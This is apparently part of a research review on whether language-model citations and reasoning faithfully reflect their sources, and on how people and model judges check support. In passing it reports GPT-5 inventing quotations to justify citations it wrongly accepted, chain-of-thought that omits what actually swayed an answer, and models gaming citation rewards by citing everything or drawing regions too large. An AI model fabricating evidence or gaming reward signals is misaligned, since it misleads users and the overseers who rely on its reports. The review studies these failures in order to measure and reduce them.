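Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint shows only that the reasoning is incomplete, since no short text can list everything that influenced a model's answer. In their own hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. But much of it, more than half for some models, passed other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with "..." to see whether the answer changed, or making the model unlearn one of the steps.

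They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning written without the hint, *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

- Direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by swapping in the reasoning that the hint produced, without showing the model the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's suggestion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the reasoning affected their answers even though it never mentioned the professor.

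This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning gives the real grounds for it. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a slanted argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to choose B. The argument helped to produce the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it why the model argued for B.

Another argument from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was the professor's suggestion, the rate reached about 90% with 16 responses, which they interpret as a sign that single responses are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its responses would get about the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and users normally see only one response. Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight length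 limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, which fits poorly with the Anthropic finding that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer.

Their judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Two of the tests had the same findings when restricted to reasoning without any of the hint's words, so the judge's errors probably don't undermine the main argument.

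Which side is right depends on what a reader needs the reasoning for. The indirect effect measures whether the steps mattered. Someone checking whether an improper influence swayed the answer needs the reasoning to mention that influence, and for that purpose an incomplete account is as bad as a false one. Hint tests may also exaggerate the problem for harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

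Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid hints altogether. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models made such predictions for 18 models, with and without their explanations, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

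For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The main results use explanations written for users, but Mayne and colleagues report the same conclusion for chains of thought. The explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't easily guess.

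Even so, about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

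## How well people and models judge support

Almost every rate of unsupported claims in the earlier sections depends on a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that decides whether evidence supports a claim. The rate will be too low if the verifier accepts too many claims, and too high if it rejects too many.

### The usual procedure

Most automatic checks of an answer follow four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein at "and" leaves a claim that begins with "He", so the software puts the name back.
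2. For each claim, the software retrieves the passages of the source that are closest in meaning.
3. A verifier compares the claim with those passages. It may be an entailment model, usually a small model trained to label a text as entailing a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. It may also be a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and can use other labels, such as "partially supported".
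4. The software combines the verdicts. Under the strict rule, an answer passes only if every claim in it passes. The alternative is to report the share of claims that passed.

When an overview passes only if every claim is judged supported, small verifier errors add up. Xu and colleagues counted about 13 claims per AI Overview. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims at random, a fully supported overview with 13 claims would pass only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

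### When splitting changes the verdict

Suppose an answer about the invented migraine trial contains the sentence "In the final month, the daltrexine group averaged 11 migraine days and the placebo group averaged 13." The trial passage supports the whole sentence. Splitting it at "and" produces the claim "The placebo group averaged 13 migraine days", which omits "in the final month". A judge could reasonably reject this claim because the placebo group began with 16 migraine days a month.

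Software can restore the qualifier, but this partly undoes the split. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that a claim with its context added back contains several facts again, so the verifier needs to know which of them to check.

The way software splits a claim greatly affects how accurately a model judges it. Dey and Collomosse had small models sort each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, then look for evidence for each slot. On FEVER, this cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Splitting the same claims into atomic claims instead gave 93.3%, so the fixed slots caused the drop.

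Even splitting claims well doesn't reliably help. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small verifiers, reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialised models, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. The gain almost vanished when each part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, and on another dataset splitting made results worse.

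### Supported parts, unsupported whole

A verifier can also fail by checking only the most obvious part of a claim. One example is the claim "Migraine days fell in both groups, but by more than twice as much with daltrexine." The drop was five days with daltrexine and three in the other group, so migraine days did fall in both, but "more than twice as much" is false. To notice this, a verifier has to do two subtractions and compare the results.

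Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models notice errors outside the most prominent part of a claim. They started from three existing benchmarks, based on clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. The unsupported claims in these benchmarks typically have one conspicuous change, such as a different number, so a judge can do well by checking only the most prominent part. For each benchmark, the researchers therefore made about 200 new claims in which that part is supported and the error lies elsewhere, often in how several facts combine. GPT-5-mini generated the claims, and people removed any that were ambiguous or accidentally true.

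All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new claims than of the ordinary unsupported ones, with drops of 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. These are some of the results for clinical trial reports:

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Ordinary unsupported claims rejected | New unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
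| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% |

The models' main difficulty seems to be combining facts, since listing the relevant facts for them didn't consistently help. They did better when the researchers also explained how the facts were related.

### Strictness and ability

A judge that rejects more unsupported claims may be better at judging, or it may just reject more claims, supported or not. To distinguish these possibilities, Liu, Rao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash instructions at five levels of strictness. At the most lenient level, the model had to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicted it. At the strictest, it had to list every part of the claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supported each part.

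They then plotted the share of supported claims that Gemini accepted against the share of unsupported claims it accepted. The points formed a smooth curve, called an ROC curve. Moving along the curve reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more able judge would be on a higher curve, accepting more supported claims while accepting the same share of unsupported ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed much harder to fool, fell on Gemini's curve. Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how strict they are by default, not in their underlying ability.

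This is reasonable for those two models, but the paper's abstract extends it to "different models", and the table above contradicts that. GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer supported claims than GPT-5.4 and also rejected fewer of the new unsupported ones. A change in strictness can't produce both differences, so GPT-4o-mini must be a worse judge. (It is also the model that scored all the citations in Seo and colleagues' study.)

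The researchers' explanation for Claude's results is also doubtful. They attribute the results to general caution because Claude accepted relatively few supported claims. But they also scored three models' written reasoning on how thoroughly it checked each part of a claim, and Claude's scored highest.

The curve shows that stricter instructions made Gemini reject more of the new claims, but also more of the supported ones. Even with the strictest instructions, Gemini did worse on the new claims than on ordinary unsupported ones. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar examples had much the same effect.

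### The right case but the wrong page

Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court opinion, and checking such a citation means reading that page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can check such citations, using about 2,000 from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma altered real citations by replacing the case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page number. The models received the paragraph with the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page.

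All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 51.5% to 82.7% in briefs. Here are five of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Unrelated cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 59.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
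| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

A page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute and the same area of law, and the models tended to treat this overlap as support. GPT-5 also invented text. One citation was for the principle that a court must read statements in context, but the substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that it claimed the page "explicitly says", although the sentence isn't there. GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two thirds of the wrong citations it accepted. Verma examined only GPT-5's errors, so other models may do this more or less often.

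A simple text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and when GPT-5 accepted one of these, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. Verma doesn't report how often such a search would reject a valid citation, for example because a lawyer had shortened the quotation.

Telling the models to check the specific page and any quoted words raised the share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 points, but they also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the instruction made them more sceptical without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from flagging 11.9% of valid citations to 36.4%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since that model caught 15 points more wrong pages and flagged only 1 point more valid citations. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 catch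 more wrong pages and flag fewer valid citations, which looks like a gain in ability.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct, because the new page may also support the statement. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of 23 citations from court opinions and another 23 from briefs. They agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

### Rejecting what the source supports

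Verifiers also make the opposite error of failing to recognize support. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built software that checks whether a scientific paper supports what its reviewers say about it. For one test, they extracted 500 claims from the papers themselves, so the correct label was always "supported". Five models, reading only the passages the software retrieved, gave that label 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the retrieval method.

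The researchers read 150 of the errors, 30 from each model. In 83 of them (55.3%), the model had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage didn't repeat a fine detail, such as an exact count or a reference to an appendix. In another 54 (36.0%), the software hadn't retrieved the passage that supported the claim. In the other 13, the software couldn't read the response.

The 55.3% is a share of errors. If that share were the same for every model, excessive strictness would have affected roughly 5% to 14% of claims. This test can't measure over-acceptance, because every claim in it is supported.

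Some of the strict verdicts may have been correct about the passage. Under Rashkin and colleagues' instructions to annotators, a retrieved passage doesn't fully support a claim that includes a count if the passage omits the count. The count presumably appears elsewhere in the paper, in which case the error comes partly from the retrieval.

### Evidence spread across a paper

Evidence is harder to retrieve when it is far from the claim it supports, such as when a claim in an introduction rests on a result several pages later. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIM-BENCH, a set of 100 AI papers in which researchers marked the main claims and the evidence for each. Six models had to find both in the full text.

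The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, were 0.59 for finding claims (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.47 for finding evidence (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence the researchers had marked, but only 34% of what it returned matched theirs. Asking for evidence one claim at a time produced up to four times as many links between claims and evidence, but many were wrong.

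When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, Javaji and colleagues measured an F1 between annotators of 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. A model can hardly be expected to agree with the annotators more than they agree with one another, so a score of 0.47 is closer to human performance than it looks. Several sentences in a paper may also be good evidence for the same claim, and a model loses points if it picks a different one from the annotators. The benchmark therefore measures whether models choose the same sentences as people more than whether they can judge support.

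All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better.

### What the test sets test

High scores on standard verification tests may not mean much if the tests are easy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims from nine widely used datasets, then sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning. In most, the model found a passage that states or contradicts the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much less common overall, although one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. Step-by-step checking made up at most about 0.9% of the cases in any dataset.

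The method probably makes the datasets look easier than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the dataset's label, and the discarded 21% presumably included many of the hardest claims. One model's explanation also may not reliably show what a claim requires, since another model might check the claim differently.

Rao and Callison-Burch open with an example that shows why matching isn't enough. A document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim is that water boils at 100°C. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model rejected the claim, while a 1-billion-parameter model that they trained to write out its reasoning accepted it. They credit the small model with handling the conversion correctly, but its reasoning first equates 100°C with 100°F and only then with 212°F. This is another case of a right answer with contradictory reasoning.

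On general claims, the small model's most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, it was excessive caution, which accounted for 41.4% of errors. The same verifier can evidently be too lenient on one kind of material and too strict on another, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which way it will err on a new task.

### People as judges

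Researchers usually validate automatic verifiers against human labels, which have problems of their own. For example, annotators can agree about the wrong thing. In the Peerify study, two annotators labelled 300 claims from real reviews and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet no model that read the full papers got more than 38% of these claims right.

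The labels explain at least part of this. The claims came from a set whose labels depended on how the papers' authors replied to reviewers. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also labelled all 800 claims in the set by checking them against the papers, using two models, with a person settling disagreements. The two sets of labels match for only 175 claims (22%), and about 20% would match by chance, given how often each label appears. Whether an author concedes a point is different from whether the paper supports it, and the high kappa does not reveal this difference.

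Annotators may also judge more leniently than their instructions allow. Studies of summaries normally apply the strict rule to a summary's sentences, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right. If two of three sentences are supported, the strict rule gives 0 (the minimum of the three verdicts) and averaging gives 0.67, which an annotator might round up to "faithful".

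To test this, they had five open models judge every sentence in four sets of summaries, then checked whether the human labels correlated better with the minimum or the average. The average correlated better for all five models on two of the sets, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five, the correlations on the largest set were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum.

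Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the error rate would have to be to undermine their conclusion, and every model's rate was below that limit in a hand-checked sample. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged a sentence. An annotator confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were real errors.

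This is good evidence that many "faithful" labels are wrong, but weaker evidence that averaging is the reason. All the correlations were below 0.5, so neither rule predicts the labels well. HaluEval, the largest set, includes news sites' own reference summaries, some of which contain stray website text. If these summaries were labeled faithful without anyone checking them, HaluEval's errors are not evidence of how annotators judge.

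A verifier that accepts claims with small errors may agree with such labels better than one that rejects them. This also complicates the evidence against splitting claims. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) found that splitting lowered DeepSeek-R1's F1 from 0.49 to 0.44 on claims from an AI research assistant. The model rejected a claim if one detail lacked support, whereas the expert annotators seemed to judge its overall meaning. Under the strict rule, the model may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed. Nearly identical claims also sometimes had different labels.

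### What a support rate can bear

If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to work out how far they distort a reported figure. Let *u* be the true share of citations that are unsupported, *h* the share of unsupported citations that the judge flags, and *f* the share of valid citations that it flags by mistake. Then

reported rate = *u* × *h* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Suppose 20% of the citations in a set of court opinions give the wrong page and the rest are valid. At the rates Verma measured, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 10.6% of the citations as unsupported, GPT-5.4 with reasoning 22.4%, and GPT-4o-mini 46.9%. GPT-5.4's figure is close to 20% only because the valid citations it would flag roughly offset the wrong ones it would miss. Almost half of the citations it flagged would be valid.

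Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*u* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also accounts for a judge's error rates in the estimate. It notes that most studies either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough corrections.

The correction works only if *h* is measured on errors as subtle as those in the data. Claude Opus 4.6 catches 99.2% of unrelated cases. Using that figure to correct the reported 10.6% would give 6.8%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected rate.

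This mistake is more likely when the judge and the writer share weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that a GPT judge may give high marks to clinical text written by another GPT model because both overlook the same errors. In that case, *h* is lowest for the errors that the writer tends to make, and the text looks better supported than it is. A judge validated on another model's output, or on errors planted by researchers, could pass and still miss the errors that this writer tends to make.

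Adding a judge from another company helps less than it would if the two judges' errors were independent. Two judges that each miss 40% of wrong pages would then both miss only 16% of them, but they would both miss 40% if they missed the same pages. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading against written criteria, found that errors were correlated even between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. Similar training could explain this, but so could faults in the human labels, because two judges that are both right about a mislabelled item will both be marked wrong.

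A support rate is more reliable for comparing two systems than for stating how many claims are unsupported, provided that the same judge scores both systems and they make similar kinds of errors. For example, suppose 20% of each system's citations were bad, but one system's bad citations named unrelated cases and the other's gave the wrong pages. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 23.1% of citations for the first system and 10.6% for the second. To establish what share of a system's claims are unsupported, a study needs people to check a sample of that system's output claim by claim, including many claims that the judge accepted.

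## What reduces the failure, and what it costs

Developers can intervene before a model writes, during training, after it answers, or in the interface that displays the answer. No remedy addresses all four questions about support: whether the evidence supports the claim, whether it supports a claim this strong, whether it settles the user's question, and whether the model based its answer on that evidence.

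| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing passages before writing | Support, and partly whether the evidence produced the answer | Answers limited to what the passages contain |
| Training on examples with the evidence removed | Whether the evidence settles the question, and partly whether it produced the answer | Some correct answers |
| Rewarding supported citations | Support | A little accuracy, and new ways to game the score |
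| Flagging weak citations afterwards | Support, and strength if the checker is strict | Time spent reviewing good citations |
| Showing readers the passage | Support and strength | The reader's time |

### Choosing the passages first

Most systems attach a source while they write a sentence or after they have written it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order:

1. The model selects short spans of the documents that bear on the question.
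2. It plans which spans each sentence of the answer will use.
3. It writes one sentence at a time from the spans assigned to that sentence.

With the migraine trial, the model might select the final-month averages of 11 and 13 and write its first sentence from those. Selecting the source before writing makes it more likely that the passage supports the sentence and that the passage produced the answer. It guarantees neither, because the model still has its parametric knowledge and can still write "daltrexine prevents migraines" from the two averages.

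A stricter version answers only with exact spans from the source, as *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) does for questions about computational linguistics papers. A small model that they trained to pick out the relevant words reached an F1 of 53.6 against human annotations, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model they tried. The benchmark has only 20 queries with five passages each, so the lead could be due to chance.

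The paper's title calls this "hallucination-free", which is true in that the system can't make up words. But an exact quote can still fail to answer the question. One query came from a question about the three conditions under which a parsing method treats two sequences as equivalent. The search missed the 1991 paper that lists them and returned passages from four others. In one of these, the annotators marked only one sentence as relevant. That sentence is about merging "equivalent states", which is on topic, but it contains none of the three conditions.

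*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses stored quotes for longer reports. Its agent saves verbatim quotes and web addresses as it searches, then draws on them when it writes. On a test of report quality, it scored 1.83 points higher than the best rival system running on the same model. But the agent also plans its searches differently, so the result doesn't show that the stored quotes made its claims better supported.

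### Asking for exact quotes

A looser method lets the model read the passages first but choose its quotes as it writes. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with 222 invented clinical questions based on four guidelines about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The prompt told the models to follow every clinical claim with a short, exact quote. Software checked that the quote was in the guideline, and a judge model decided whether it supported the whole claim. The last column below adds the claims for which a second search of the sections the model had already read found a supporting quote.

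| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quote fully supports | After a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, and its quotes at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims, but they left out some of the supporting detail. For nearly half of its claims, full support was in text the model had read but hadn't quoted.

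Part of this gap may come from the instructions, since the prompt specified short quotes and a detailed claim is hard to support with a short quote. The judge was also given only the question, the claim and its quotes, so a quote that needed the previous sentence for context could fail. Zhang and colleagues found that longer claims explain only part of the gap. The second search takes little effort and helps readers check a claim, but it finds evidence after the sentence has been written, so it can't show what the sentence was based on.

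Software can also force a model to quote exactly. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on two small open models. The first is only an instruction to quote exactly. The second blocks any word that would depart from the source while the model is quoting. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces a near-quote with the most similar text in the document. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the overlap between its quotes and the annotated evidence rose from 12.8 with the first method to 55.1 with the second and 61.9 with the third. For Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, it fell from 28.8 with the first to about 21 with either the second or the third. The software also discards an answer if the model keeps failing to follow the required format.

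### Training with the evidence removed

A model that has only ever seen claims with their evidence has no reason to learn what to do without it. REAL, the training method from Deng and colleagues, gives a fact-checking model two copies of each example. One has all the sentences, and the model learns to give the right verdict and cite the evidence. The other lacks the evidence, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The quantity that training minimises is

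−log P(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log P(not enough information, no citation | *c*, *S* without *E*)

where *c* is the claim, *S* the set of sentences, *l* the correct verdict and *E* the evidence for it. Each term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the desired response, so keeping the old verdict after the evidence has gone now carries a penalty.

The second copy is a fair training example only if it really lacks the evidence. The annotators hadn't marked every relevant sentence, so Deng and colleagues had three other models look for extra evidence and added the sentences that most of the models chose.

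On FEVER, the share of its accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost when the program deleted its cited sentences rose from 43.79% to 99.06%. The researchers trained it only on FEVER, yet the figure was also above 92% on the three other datasets. Their paper says REAL achieves this "without sacrificing fact-checking performance". Compared with the untrained model, that is right, since accuracy rose on all four datasets. The comparison with other ways of training the same model is less favourable:

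| Accuracy on | Standard fine-tuning | REAL without the evidence-removed copies | Full REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18% | 96.06% | 95.66% |
| SciFact | 90.04% | 91.07% | 89.39% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45% | 84.79% | 74.86% |
| Check-COVID | 87.91% | 91.08% | 88.90% |

The middle column is the better baseline because it includes the extra evidence and lacks only the second copies that full REAL has. Adding those copies lowered accuracy on every dataset, by 0.4 points on FEVER, about 2 on SciFact and Check-COVID, and 10 on Climate-FEVER.

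Some of that lost accuracy may not matter much. With standard fine-tuning, the model kept 96% of its accuracy on Climate-FEVER when the sentences it had cited were removed, so many of its correct verdicts can't have depended on them. Because the tests had no claims labelled "not enough information", every abstention counted as an error, even if a careful reader would also have abstained. Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, so cases that warrant abstention are probably common there. A developer choosing between the two models would still want to know about the 10-point drop.

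Deletion tests may also overstate how well REAL works, because REAL uses deletion in training. A model could learn to check whether some sentence seems to settle the claim, and then recall the verdict from memory. It would pass the test without using what the sentence says. Replacing a fact in the evidence with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, would better test whether the evidence determines the verdict.

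### Rewarding good citations

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding search agents for correct answers doesn't measurably improve their citations. The obvious response is to reward the citations as well.

*RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with all the rewards scored 0.977 out of 1 for faithfulness to the cited cells. Without the faithfulness reward, it scored 0.117. It still cited real cells in the right format, but more or less at random. The faithfulness reward slightly reduced the quality of the answers, with an F1 of 0.619 compared with 0.635 without it.

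*MedAgent-R1* (2026) has similar results for medical questions. Removing all the faithfulness rewards raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 28.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged (75.1% to 74.8%). One important component, a gate, withholds credit for a correct answer if the reasoning behind it is unfaithful. Removing only the gate raised fabrication to 12.8%, presumably because the model could again earn credit for correct answers with bad reasoning.

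These comparisons are good evidence that a model won't learn to cite well just by learning to answer well. They are weaker evidence of how well the trained models cite, because if the test score resembles the one used as a reward, part of the gain may be skill at getting high scores rather than better citation.

A citation reward also needs protection against shortcuts. The simplest is to cite everything, which makes it likely that the right document is somewhere in the list. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a judge model to score whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant ones. In *MCite-RL* (2026), where models cite regions of an image, a model without a reward for its final citation drew its regions far too large. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores each claim in a research report by combining recall and precision:

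F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

This score is zero if either part is zero, so a relevant citation gets no credit if it doesn't support the claim. For a claim without a citation, the judge checks whether it needed one. That is sensible, but it could encourage a model to write bland claims that need no evidence.

Rewards can also teach a model when to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives a correct answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention some value *r* in between. If we ignore the citation reward, *r* sets a confidence threshold for answering, much like the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Raising *r* leads to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the developer has to decide how many right answers to give up for each wrong one avoided.

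### Flagging what gets through

A checker can look for unsupported citations once an answer exists, but its own mistakes make its verdicts hard to rely on. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, accept that the checker is imperfect and try to put a limit on how much it misses. Their method, called conformal prediction, works as follows:

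1. A small model scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim.
2. The researchers take *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort them by score.
3. They choose the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss, α, and multiply (*n* + 1) by (1 − α), rounding up. Call the result *k*.
4. The *k*-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the system flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

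Suppose there are 99 labelled citations and α is 0.1. Then *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of landing at or below the threshold. This holds for any checker, but a bad one flags more sound citations.

The system is guaranteed to flag at least nine in ten unsupported citations on average, provided that they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how many supported citations the system flags, or ensure that nine in ten of the *unflagged* citations are supported.

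The proviso matters because Goo and colleagues set their threshold with easy examples, in which the passage came from the right paper but wasn't the one that answered the question. On new examples of that kind, the system caught 90%, as promised. It caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Real citation errors are probably between the two in difficulty.

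At the easy threshold, the system flagged 3.3% of the citations from OpenScholar, a tool that writes literature reviews. That leaves little to review, but the flagged citations can include 90% of the unsupported ones only if less than about 3.7% of all citations are unsupported. Goo and colleagues compared five checkers and found rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to 18% in the systems they studied, depending on how strict the checker was.

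Resetting the threshold to catch 90% of the hard cases would flag about 46% of all citations. If 3% to 18% of citations are actually unsupported, the system would wrongly flag 30 to 43 of every 100 citations. With that many false flags, using the system may be no better than having a person check every citation.

The system marks these good citations for review and leaves the sentence in place. Before flagging a citation, it looks for a better passage among those the model had, and moves the citation there if the checker approves. This makes the citation correct, but not faithful. In tests where a supporting passage was known to exist, simple word matching ranked it first 69% of the time. In real answers, most of the claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage to move the citation to.

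The system checks whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the answer as a whole was premature. Bronder's automatic check addresses this by finding and fetching a missing value that could change the answer, but so far only for artificial tables.

### Letting the reader check

Interfaces can help readers judge for themselves whether a source supports a claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) matches claims from scientific papers to the passages behind them and picks out those relevant to the user's question. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) extracts passages from a cited paper that support or contradict a claim. The contradicting passages are particularly useful because a reader who sees only supporting ones can't tell what a model left out. Sarkar and colleagues propose that interfaces also label the kind of support, such as quotation, deduction or a step that needs an assumption. This would help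 most with overstatement because the label would show where the source's support ends.

All of this depends on people looking at the evidence. In earlier studies of AI answers with links, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI system's verdict. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict, the system's stated certainty and two documents that opened with a click. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

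| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Convenience probably explains much of the difference from earlier studies, though these participants were paid to judge claims, so they had more reason to open the documents than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

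People who had an explanation opened fewer documents, so they seem to have partly relied on it instead of the evidence. But this made no clear difference to their decisions. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, and people in every group accepted roughly a third of the wrong verdicts.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people evaluate the system, but the experiment can't show this because every group had the evidence. Their results on trust are also hard to interpret. They report that people who trusted the system more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.43, but the correlations they give for the three groups are all negative. That could happen if the groups differed a lot in how much they trusted the system, but the researchers found no such difference.

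Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources to prevent bias, and the participants' comments show that some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Several took statistics as a sign of credibility. Showing a passage lets readers check whether it supports the claim, but they also need to know who wrote it.

### The price of staying close to the source

A model that follows its sources strictly will repeat their mistakes. Neither a passage-first system nor a perfect citation checker would catch the hot-dog hoax. When Goo and colleagues tested their checker on whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion, its verdicts matched the correct answers barely more often than expected by chance. They intended this, because the checker's job is to judge whether a source supports a claim, so someone still has to judge the source itself.

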